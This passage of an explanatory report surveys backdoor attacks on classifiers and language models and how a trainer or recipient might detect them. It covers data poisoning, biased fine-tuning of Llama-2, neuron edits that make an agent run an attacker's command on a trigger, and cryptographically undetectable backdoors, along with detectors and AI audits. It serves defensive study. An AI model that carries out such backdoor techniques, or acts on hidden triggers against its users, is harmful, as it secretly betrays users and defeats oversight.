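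Feng and colleagues attribute the transfer to the regions that classifiers leave between classes. Few ordinary examples lie there, so a handful of poisoned ones can move the boundary a long way without affecting much else. In their analysis, the chance that the attack fails falls exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, while the loss of clean accuracy grows only with their share of the data. The argument isn't specific to any architecture, but it assumes that each poisoned example acts independently and that the model's error has a simple, bowl-like shape near its minimum, which they admit is a strong assumption. Deep networks don't satisfy it in general, so the measured success rates are better evidence of transfer than the proof.

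The attacker still needs suitable data for the substitute. With a collection 5 per cent the size of the victim's training set, the success rate was about 90 per cent, and with 15 to 20 per cent it was at least 99.5 per cent. The attack also lowered the clean accuracy of convolutional networks on TinyImageNet by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points in Feng and colleagues' own results, although they put the loss below 0.5 per cent. A trainer with an earlier clean model for comparison might well notice a drop of that size.

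### What a supplier gains from full control

A supplier does not need a substitute. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, studied a supplier who fine-tunes Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, to give biased answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They varied the share of poisoned examples, taking 5 per cent as typical of a contributor who has to avoid notice, and 33, 50 and 100 per cent as options open to a supplier. They did not compare otherwise identical attackers with and without the weights, so their results are better evidence about the effect of controlling the data than about the effect of seeing the layers.

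Another language model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the clean model scored 0.13. When Das and colleagues fine-tuned the model directly on negative answers derived from its own outputs, the score ranged across the three subjects from 0.11 to 0.15 with 5 per cent poison and from 0.24 to 0.58 with 100 per cent, so full control of the data clearly helped this attack. But Virtual Prompt Injection, an attack whose poisoned answers came from the more capable GPT-4, scored 0.25 to 0.51 with only 5 per cent poison, and more poison did not raise its score. Das and colleagues attribute its success to the quality of the answers, which a contributor could get from GPT-4 as easily as a supplier could. EmbedX, an attack that does use the model's internal representations of words, scored about 0.2 whatever the share of poison. None of the attacks made the answers much more positive,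 probably because the clean model's answers were already so positive.

More poison made one of the backdoors harder to remove. Das and colleagues tried CROW, which fine-tunes a suspect model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. CROW returned the scores of the directly fine-tuned models to between 0.10 and 0.13, even when every training example had been poisoned. But the models backdoored with Virtual Prompt Injection still scored 0.18 to 0.40 with 5 per cent poison and 0.32 to 0.58 with 100 per cent. On the subject of OpenAI, the fully poisoned model was more negative after CROW (0.58) than before it (0.49).

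After CROW, the models' average scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also fell to between 0.29 and 0.40, from 0.46 for the untouched clean model. Das and colleagues do not compare these scores with those of a clean model that had been through CROW, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the backdoor. A second method, CleanGen, did better. It compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a trusted clean reference model and replaces suspicious words. No negative backdoor scored above 0.19 afterwards, and the test scores hardly changed. But CleanGen requires two models in memory, and the reference in these tests was the model the attacker had started from, which a recipient may not have.

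Access to the weights matters more when the supplier does more than choose training examples. A supplier can alter a few neurons directly or, under cryptographic assumptions, hide a backdoor from a defender who has all the weights. Control of the data alone is not enough to do either.

### What the trainer can read in the layers

The trainer can run every example through the finished network and look at activations that a data contributor never sees. Two methods from 2018 use these activations, but both require the training data as well as the weights, so a recipient who has only the model cannot use them to find the poisoned examples.

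Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the observation that, if some of the images labelled "bird" are really planes with a trigger, the label covers two groups. The groups overlap too much in the raw pixels to tell apart. Inside the network they separate, because the trigger alone is such a good predictor of the label that training amplifies it. The method has five steps:

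1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record the activations *R*(*x*) of every example *x* at one of the later layers, and compute their average, *R̄*.
3. Find the direction *v* in which the activations vary most around that average.
4. Give each example the score ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)², which is large if the example lies far out in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

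The trainer must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from each class. For a limit of 250 images in CIFAR-10, it discards 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned. In experiments by Tran and colleagues, 250 poisoned images caused the network to misclassify about 90 per cent of triggered images. Removing the flagged images and retraining brought the error on triggered images to within 1 percentage point of a clean network's.

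Tran and colleagues also prove when the two groups will separate. If *ε* is the share of poisoned examples under a label and *σ*² limits how much each group varies in any direction, it is enough that

‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*,

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average activations of the clean and poisoned groups. At 5 per cent poison, the averages must be about 11*σ* apart. Five mislabelled images in a class of 5,000, as in the attack by Feng and colleagues, are 0.1 per cent, and the required distance rises to about 77*σ*. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. Still, the guarantee weakens just as attackers learn to manage with fewer examples.

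*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on a similar difference. A poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign may get the same label, but the network computes that label differently for each. The trainer records the activations of the last hidden layer, sorts them by label, compresses them to about ten numbers per example, and divides each label's examples into two clusters. This produces two clusters even in clean data, so the trainer must decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and see how it classified the examples left out. If it assigned most of them to another class, they were probably mislabelled. The trainer can also check whether one cluster is unusually small, or whether two clusters fit the data much better than one.

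Chen and colleagues identified nearly every poisoned image by clustering the activations on handwritten digits with 10 per cent poison, while clustering the raw images was right only 58.6 per cent of the time. They had similar success with traffic signs and film reviews. However, poison made up at least a tenth of the target class in these tests, and on the traffic signs they could not plant a working backdoor with less.

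Later researchers found many cases in which the activations don't separate so neatly. The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. Spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images in most of the class pairs tested, even though the researchers told the method which class to examine and let it flag 135 images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) likewise notes that subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10, separate poorly. Yet Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors from the same data set, which suggests that the defence's success depends on details other than the trigger's size.

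Khaddaj and colleagues compared activation clustering and spectral signatures in eight settings on CIFAR-10. They measured how often the retrained network classified triggered images correctly, which a clean network would do about 86 per cent of the time. When mislabelled poison made up 1.5 per cent of the training data, the figure was 19.9 per cent without a defence, 19.7 per cent after activation clustering and 31.0 per cent after spectral signatures. Spectral signatures restored accuracy to more than 82 per cent in three of the four settings with correctly labelled poison. Accuracy stayed at 31 per cent or less in three of the four settings with mislabelled poison, the type of attack spectral signatures were designed for. Khaddaj and colleagues' own method, based on feature strength, reached at least 83 per cent in all eight settings, but it takes far more computation.

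Inspecting a model's internal layers also can't settle whether anyone planted a backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that work on models nobody poisoned. When the researchers mixed triggered images with clean ones, the measure of how well two clusters fit could not distinguish the mixtures from entirely clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixtures.

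Spectral signatures are still used. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits them for models of program code, where attacks with 1 per cent poisoned data succeeded every time. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies them to federated learning, in which many clients train one model together without sharing their data. Each client uses spectral signatures to pick out suspicious examples before a further cleaning step. This seems a sensible role for them, since they take little computation but catch only some of the poison.

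### Whether to hide the architecture

A trainer can't rely on keeping the architecture secret to prevent backdoors, because an attacker who doesn't know it can still prepare effective poison wherever a good substitute exists. Feng and colleagues' black-box attacker succeeded against unfamiliar networks, and the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed no substitute at all. Secrecy also doesn't help against a supplier, since the supplier picked the architecture.

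Keeping the model secret might still help with detection. Chen and colleagues argue that a contributor who wants to evade activation clustering must produce examples that look normal inside the network under every architecture and training setting the trainer might choose. In 2018, they saw no obvious way to do this. Researchers have since found ways to make poisoned examples stand out less in the internal layers, and Feng and colleagues list one such attack as requiring neither the victim's model nor its data. That attacker does have to anticipate the type of defence, so a trainer would benefit more from hiding how it screens the data than from hiding which network it trains.

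Hiding the architecture helps the defender a little. The attack's success rate fell by about five percentage points when the substitute was the wrong type of network, and an attacker who doesn't know the architecture may need to add more poison to be confident of success. But unlike a cryptographic key, an architecture is hard to replace once it leaks.

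## Deployment: what a recipient can learn from a finished model

A supplier usually keeps the training records, so the recipient has to judge the model from whatever the supplier provides. If Snoogle hosts the loan classifier, the bank may see only "approve" or "refuse", but if the bank downloads the model file, it can read every weight. More access allows more tests, but each test still relies on a guess about a trigger the recipient has never seen, or about how somebody might have planted a backdoor.

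| What the recipient has | What it can test | What it still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether any of many inputs leads to suspicious behaviour | Some input will contain the trigger, and the target behaviour is recognisable |
| Output probabilities | Whether the model's probabilities resemble those of models with known backdoors | The backdoor resembles the ones the recipient practised on |
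| Weights and activations | Whether a small pattern forces an output, or whether some weights look abnormal | The trigger is small and fixed, or the model memorised it, or the backdoor left a familiar mark in the weights |
| A reference model | What changed between the reference and the delivered model | The reference is clean and really is the model's ancestor |
| The training data | Whether some examples look poisoned | The data are genuine and complete, and the backdoor came from them |

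### Outputs only

A bank that sees only the model's decisions can submit altered applications and look for odd approvals. Its chances of finding a backdoor depend on how well it guesses the form of the trigger. If the trigger were a particular four-digit ending to the requested amount, the bank could take one application that the model would normally reject, try all 10,000 endings and find it. If the trigger also required a particular age between 18 and 80, there would be 630,000 combinations. The bank might never find a trigger computed from the whole application with a secret key, as Goldwasser and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions.

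No one can list every possible input to a chatbot, but some of the text a chatbot produces resembles its training data. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, use this resemblance by sending each reply back to the model as the next user message, so that the conversation drifts away from its starting point. They fine-tuned six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to answer requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack. They ran loops of up to ten steps from each of 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke. For comparison, they sent each prompt ten times without feeding the replies back.

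The loops activated a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.2 per cent), and at least once in five of the six models. Repetition without feedback worked for only one combination, whose prompt mentioned lost credentials. On the six clean base models, two loops raised false alarms, both with Llama-3.2, which had begun to write about surveillance while the test was searching for suspicious keywords.

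Hasan and Hossain report false alarms on 0.17 per cent of queries to clean models, but a recipient has to accept or reject a whole model. Rejecting every model that raised at least one alarm would have excluded five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Stopping every loop after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still caught the same five models, but this calculation uses the original runs, so it needs testing on new ones.

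The loops worked because sending a model's reply back as a user message leads it to write more text like the user messages in its fine-tuning data. Here, 80 per cent of those messages were triggers, so the models often wrote a trigger themselves and responded to it at the next step. Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks poison only 1 to 3 per cent of the data, and they have not tested the method at such rates. The recipient must also recognise the target behaviour, which is easy when a model prints the name of an attack but much harder when it writes code with a subtle flaw or approves an extra loan.

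ICLScan, which also needs only text outputs, relies on backdoored models learning a second backdoor unusually easily from examples in the prompt. According to Hasan and Hossain, it detects backdoors almost perfectly with 10 to 20 queries, but the defender has to know the type of target behaviour in advance.

### Output probabilities

A classifier that returns "approve, 0.71" gives the bank more information than one that returns only "approve". A backdoor may shift these probabilities even on inputs where it doesn't change the decision, but it is hard to know what such a shift looks like.

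*ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector to recognise backdoored models from examples. The defender trains many models for the suspect model's task, half of them clean and half with backdoors whose triggers vary at random in pattern, size and transparency. The defender then trains the detector together with a set of artificial images, adjusting both until the detector can tell which models have backdoors from the probabilities they assign to those images. The defender then submits the same images to the suspect model and passes its probabilities to the detector.

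Earlier detectors of this kind learned features specific to the architectures they were trained on and often failed on others. Yang and colleagues add layers that process the probabilities before the detector uses them. During training, a separate network learns to identify the architecture from the processed values, while the added layers learn to prevent this.

The evaluation of the method covered 16,896 models. The performance measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC for BadNets-style patches across three familiar and three unfamiliar architectures, with MNTD, an earlier detector, for comparison.

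| Images | ARCGEN, familiar architectures | ARCGEN, unfamiliar architectures | MNTD, unfamiliar architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.96–0.99 | 0.62–0.94 | 0.52–0.57 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.58–0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.75–0.88 | 0.52–0.58 |

ARCGEN is a clear improvement, but a recipient who doesn't know their model's architecture cannot tell whether ARCGEN's AUC for that architecture is 0.94 or 0.62. Guessing the trigger correctly seems to matter less. On handwritten digits, ARCGEN detected wavy-stripe triggers, which it had not been trained on, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.97.

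The recipient's knowledge of the training data does matter. Yang and colleagues gave the defender 45 per cent of each training set and the attacker the rest, so both drew on the same source. In a further test, they trained the detector on ten ImageNet classes and applied it to models trained on ten others. For patch triggers on unfamiliar architectures, the AUC fell from 0.80–0.94 to 0.73–0.83. An adaptive attacker who knew the whole detector, including its artificial images, reduced the AUC to 0.69 across all architectures in the most damaging test.

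The practice models took 48 hours to train on eight graphics processors, and a task with a different number of classes requires a new detector. A bank could do this to check a small classifier, but training more than 1,500 large language models to check one would not be feasible.

### Using the weights to search for a trigger

With the weights, the recipient can calculate how a small change to any part of an input would affect the output, and can use these calculations to search for a trigger. This search is called trigger reconstruction, and *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced its best-known version.

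A backdoor acts as a shortcut to the target label. Turning pictures of many different things into "truck" should normally take large changes, but if "truck" is the target of a backdoor, a small patch will do it. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out how Neural Cleanse looks for such a patch:

1. Choose a label and search for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give this label to clean images from the other classes.
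2. Repeat the search for every label, which gives one candidate trigger per label.
3. Measure the size of each candidate by adding up the changes it makes to the image.
4. Check whether one candidate is much smaller than the others. If so, treat it as the trigger and its label as the target.

The last step uses an anomaly index. If *s* is the size of the smallest candidate, *m* is the median size and *MAD* is the median distance of all the sizes from *m*, then

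anomaly index = |*s* − *m*| / (1.4826 × *MAD*).

Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the candidates have sizes 25, 88, 92, 94, 96, 98, 100, 102, 104 and 110. The median is 97 and the median distance from it is 5, so the index for the smallest candidate is 72 / 7.4, or about 9.7. According to *BELT* (2023), an index above 2 means the model is more than 95 per cent likely to have a backdoor. It is safer to read the index as a measure of how unusual the smallest candidate is, since the formula does not include how common backdoors are.

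This test would be useless for the bank, whatever Snoogle had done. A loan classifier has two labels and therefore two candidates. Their sizes are always equally far from the median, so the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67. The test needs enough labels to establish what size is normal. It also assumes that one fixed pattern works on many inputs, but Snoogle's key may produce a different alteration for each application.

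The recipient also needs clean examples, as *BadEncoder* (2021) notes. The paper points out that Neural Cleanse cannot inspect an image encoder directly, because an encoder turns pictures into lists of numbers for other models to use and has no labels to search through. When the researchers built classifiers on backdoored encoders and tested those instead, every anomaly index was below 2.

Finding a pattern that works like a trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse can reconstruct "triggers" that work almost every time for classes nobody had poisoned. One reconstruction on CIFAR-10 looked like an aeroplane and made the classifier predict "airplane". Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball poses the same difficulty. The search can also settle on a poor pattern and miss a real patch, the kind of trigger Wang and colleagues designed it to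 find.

### Why language models need a different search

A classifier with ten labels requires ten searches for a trigger, one per label, but a language model has no comparable list of outputs. The target behaviour might be an insult, a faulty program or a false claim in any wording. The inputs are also harder to search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many models exceed, allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. Tokens are discrete, so a search can't change one slightly and see whether the result improves, as it can with a pixel.

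One way round this is to search for the target behaviour instead of the trigger. Hasan and Hossain describe a scanner called BAIT, which exploits the strong links that training creates between successive words of a fixed malicious answer. Given the first word, the rest tend to follow even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checks, across ordinary prompts, whether the model assigns unusually high probability to its continuation. This requires only output probabilities and a manageable number of starting points, in the tens of thousands. BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models, but it depends on the target being a more or less fixed sequence.

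Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, look for the trigger in text that the model itself produces. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no reference model, training data or knowledge of the target behaviour. It works in three stages:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Language models sometimes reproduce memorised training examples when prompted like this.
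2. Find strings of characters that recur in the outputs, which reduces the search from the whole vocabulary to a short list.
3. Place each candidate before ordinary prompts and measure the model's response. A real trigger tends to make the answers less varied and very different from the usual ones. It also changes the attention weights, which record how strongly the processing of one token draws on another.

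The scanner's first stage relies on memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that twelve backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small language model, reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, often including the trigger. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, but the amount showed no clear relationship to model size.

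According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed malicious outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it reconstructed working triggers in most of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. AI News reports that the scanner outperformed BAIT and ICLScan, though it may have trouble with triggers that depend on context.

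A later experiment casts some doubt on the memorisation stage. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This was only a partial test of the scanner, because the researchers used one sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens. But a manner of writing doesn't recur as a fixed string, so the second stage would probably have worked poorly even with more leaked examples.

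A recipient who looks for a backdoor in the model's activations also needs a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) finds internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention in a backdoored model concentrates on trigger words only when the input contains them. A recipient who runs only ordinary prompts may therefore record every activation and find no sign of the backdoor.

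### Looking for the alteration instead of the trigger

Some tests on the weights don't involve a trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, by altering fewer than ten neurons, someone who can change a finished language model can make an agent built on it issue an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Microsoft's scanner might well miss such a backdoor, because the attacker doesn't train the model on poisoned text that it could reproduce.

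Zeng and colleagues tested whether a recipient could detect the alteration without the original model. They assembled 114 altered checkpoints, all variants of three base models, and 103 unaltered ones from public sources. They first gave each checkpoint to two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the checkpoint. Neither received a reference model, the trigger or any hint about where to look.

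| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 altered | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 altered | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

The audits only partly support the claim in Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) that frontier agents can detect the threat. When Astra or Opus classified a checkpoint as altered, the classification was nearly always correct. But Astra never classified a checkpoint as clean, and about a third of the checkpoints that Opus classified as clean contained a backdoor, compared with roughly half of the whole collection.

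Zeng and colleagues then studied how the AI models had identified altered checkpoints and turned two of their methods into fixed measurements. Both detect neurons in the last layer whose weights are unusually large or small compared with the others. They added three measurements based on their knowledge of how the alteration works. They fitted a simple statistical classifier to 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the remaining 66.

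The combined detector caught 32 of the 35 altered test checkpoints (91.4 per cent) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent). If backdoors were rare, most flagged checkpoints would therefore be clean. The two measurements derived from the AI models' audits caught just as many altered checkpoints on their own, but wrongly flagged 32.3 per cent of the clean ones. The three measurements based on the alteration itself also wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent, but caught only 80 per cent of the altered checkpoints.

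The detector needs neither the trigger nor a reference model, but much of its precision comes from knowledge of the attack. It was also trained on altered versions of all three base models, so every altered checkpoint in the test was closely related to others in the training set. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of alterations. A backdoor from data poisoning, which training can spread over many weights, might not show up in these measurements.

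### Adding a reference model or the training data

A recipient who has a reference model can check what changed instead of searching the finished model for anything unusual. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a checkpoint with the base model its publisher declares. Fine-tuning or storing the weights at lower precision changes many weights, whereas the alteration they studied changes a few by a lot, so it should stand out.

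Comparing a finished model with its declared base model is less useful when the backdoor came from fine-tuning, because the effects of poisoned and legitimate examples are mixed together in the same weights. The recipient also has to trust the base model. If it already contained the backdoor, the comparison would show no suspicious change.

Snoogle trained its classifier from scratch, so there is no earlier model for the bank to request. The bank could train its own classifier for comparison, but even two honest training runs can produce quite different weights. It could instead compare the classifiers' decisions, but they would disagree about some ordinary applications even without a backdoor. The backdoor would affect the decision only on a triggered application, and the bank has none.

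With the training data, a recipient could use the same detection methods as a trainer, such as spectral signatures and activation clustering. A recipient is unlikely to get more access than this, and it helps only if the supplier provides the data it actually used and the backdoor came from those data.

### What published evaluations give the defender

Nearly 60 per cent of the defences that Abad and colleagues review work on a model after training, which is the recipient's situation. In their own threat models, they assume that the defender has a clean holdout set (trusted examples that the supplier did not use for training), and they call this assumption standard. Someone who downloads a specialised model may have no such examples. Many defences also need additional models, and some need clean examples from the original training data, which Abad and colleagues consider unrealistic for models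 shared with many users.

Most published tests are also fairly easy. More than 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, while only about 20 per cent were tested on the full ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and more than a million images. Most of the papers do not discuss what the defence does to a clean model, which is a serious omission for a recipient who doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

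To see how far the results depend on such choices, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers, using five attacks, four architectures and three data sets. They found that:

- **Larger data sets defeated most defences.** On ImageNet-1K, only one defence, Metasift, kept the attack success rate at or below 1 per cent while preserving clean accuracy. Metasift works on the data before training, so a recipient who has only the model could not use it.
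- **The share of poisoned data changed the ranking.** On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate under a defence called Scale-Up rose from 49 to 84 per cent as the share of poison increased from 0.5 to 20 per cent. Under another, NAD, it fell from 32 to 25 per cent.
- **Some defences damaged clean models.** Also on CIFAR-100, models without a backdoor had an average accuracy of 82 per cent under a defence called BadExpert and only 40 per cent under one called I-BAU.
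- **Repeating an experiment could change the result.** In ten runs with identical settings, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

They also tried to identify poisoned models with Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks on several architectures but missed successful Narcissus attacks, which use poisoned examples with correct labels. On average, the detectors did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures. Researchers favour ResNets and BadNets in their tests, so published detection rates may be higher than a recipient should expect.

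Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings throughout and admit that this probably understated how well several defences can perform. But a recipient who doesn't know the attack would struggle to choose better settings.

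## Why full access to the weights may still not reveal a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors evade every efficient detector, even one with access to all the weights. A recipient therefore can't count on better detectors to eventually catch every backdoor that current ones miss. Earlier researchers had usually called a backdoor undetectable because it got past the detectors of the time, and somebody would then build a detector that caught it.

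### Three games

The definitions compare *Train*, the honest training procedure that the bank asked for, with *Backdoor*, the procedure that Snoogle secretly runs instead. Each definition is a game with an efficient player, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, where *n* sets the size of the problem.

| Property | Who plays | What the player receives | How the player wins |
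|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box undetectability | A defender, against a referee who secretly runs either *Train* or *Backdoor* | The classifier's answers to any inputs the defender submits | By naming the algorithm that produced the classifier |
| White-box undetectability | The same defender and referee | A complete description of the classifier, including every weight | By naming the algorithm that produced the classifier |
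| Non-replicability | Someone without the key who wants to use the backdoor, against a referee who holds the key | The classifier, and triggered versions of any inputs the player chooses | By finding two nearby inputs that the classifier treats differently, without reusing a triggered input from the referee |

A defender who guesses which algorithm produced the classifier is right half the time, so the definitions of undetectability measure how much better than guessing a defender can do. Let *p* be the probability that the defender answers "backdoored" when *Backdoor* produced the classifier, and *q* the probability of the same answer when *Train* did. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient defender, |*p* − *q*| is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below every fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows.

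An undetectable backdoor must also leave accuracy almost unchanged. If the backdoored classifier did noticeably worse on ordinary data, the defender could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy.

Non-replicability concerns people who have seen triggered examples and want to make more, such as a customer of Snoogle's who bought one altered application and doesn't want to pay for others. Many classifiers have ordinary weaknesses that anyone can exploit, so the definition compares such a person with someone who receives only the classifier. The backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered examples improves the person's chances of making a new one by no more than a negligible amount.

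### A trigger the defender cannot forge

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction works for any kind of model. They introduce it with a simpler version, in which an extra component of the network checks *n* yes-or-no conditions on the input and overrides the model's decision if all of them hold. With 128 conditions, a given application would meet them all with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so a bank that only sends queries would almost certainly never find the trigger. But anyone who can read the weights can find the conditions and satisfy them.

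A digital signature removes this weakness. The signer keeps a signing key private and publishes a verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check whether a signature belongs to a message, but only the holder of the signing key can produce a valid signature. Even someone who has seen many signed messages cannot sign a new one. The backdoored classifier's extra component treats one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component decides the outcome. Otherwise, the original classifier does.

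The weights contain only the verification key, so a bank that reads all of them learns exactly what the component checks for but still cannot produce an input that passes. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the signing key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The backdoor is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Digital signatures in general depend on the same assumption.

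Anyone who examines the network closely enough can see the component, so the construction is not white-box undetectable. A bank that found it could reject the classifier without learning a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show that one signature scheme fits into a four-layer network and might look fairly natural there, but they could not prove that it would stay hidden. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the signature method to image classification. For language models, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier construction with a similar limit. No efficient search can find its triggers, even with the weights, but the construction does not fully hide that a backdoor exists.

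### An honest training run with altered randomness

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights, the supplier must not add a visible component. Goldwasser and colleagues do this by running the prescribed training algorithm on unmodified data and changing only the random numbers the algorithm uses.

Their main example is Random Fourier Features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Training never changes these weights. It sets only the output weights, which combine the results of the hidden layer into a decision. Each hidden unit computes

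φ(*x*) = cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*)),

where *g* is the unit's list of random weights and *b* is a random offset.

Snoogle draws each *g* from a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a secret regularity: multiplying *g* by the key almost always gives a number very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −0.5. Adding the key to an application therefore shifts each cosine by half a turn, plus or minus whole turns that have no effect, so every hidden unit changes sign. This reverses the decision, whatever output weights training produced, unless the application was already very close to the boundary.

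The lists of weights, viewed as points in space, form a cloud that looks round from almost every direction. Along the secret direction, the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows the direction can see the layers immediately, but for anyone else, telling the layered cloud from a round one is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard.

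Getting the training data and the random numbers as well would not help the bank, because the proof covers a defender who has both. The bank would have to control where the random numbers come from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. Snoogle would then have to prove that it used those numbers, which takes considerably more computation than the training. This remedy also suits only a client who knows which algorithm it wants.

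A drawback for Snoogle is that the alteration is the same for every application, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract the original from the altered version to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

It is also unclear how much the key helps Snoogle. Goldwasser and colleagues emphasise that using it takes a much smaller change to the input than exploiting naturally occurring weaknesses does. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that this does not rule out someone doing equally well without the key, and report an efficient method for doing better without it. If so, the backdoor is well hidden but gives Snoogle little that a determined stranger could not get, much as with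 Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball.

Planting this backdoor doesn't require special tools. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with two standard Python numerical libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models in the weights or the outputs. However, they did not reproduce the argument from lattice problems, and standard statistical tests are not the strongest way to look for a hidden direction. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the backdoor is easy to build than that it is hard to find.

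### Sparse PCA and pre-trained classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues extend the white-box guarantee from networks with a single layer of random features, which few people download, to pre-trained image classifiers. Their attacker changes only an ordinary classifier's fully connected layers, the final layers that turn an image's features into a choice of class. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image.

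Their proof depends on the Sparse PCA detection problem (PCA, or principal component analysis, is a method for finding the directions in which data vary most). Imagine a set of points in several hundred dimensions. The points form either a round cloud or one that is stretched along a single direction, and this direction involves only a few of the coordinates. The problem is to decide which kind of cloud it is. Formally, *t* points come from one of two distributions,

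*N*(0, *I*) or *N*(0, *I* + *θvv*ᵀ),

where *v* is an unknown direction with only *k* non-zero coordinates and *θ* measures the stretch. Knowing which coordinates to examine would make the problem much easier, but there are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 coordinates out of 512. Faster methods than trying every choice exist, but researchers believe that none of them is efficient when *θ* is small enough.

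Choudhary and colleagues also had to decide what to compare the backdoored classifier with. With random features, everyone knows the distribution that honest weights come from. Nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained classifier. They therefore define a clean reference, which is the original classifier with a little Gaussian noise added to some of its final weights. If *w* is one column of those weights and *η* is the noise, the two versions are

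clean reference: *w* + *η*
backdoored: *w* + *η* + *ξs*,

where *s* is the secret sparse direction and *ξ* is a random amount that differs from column to column.

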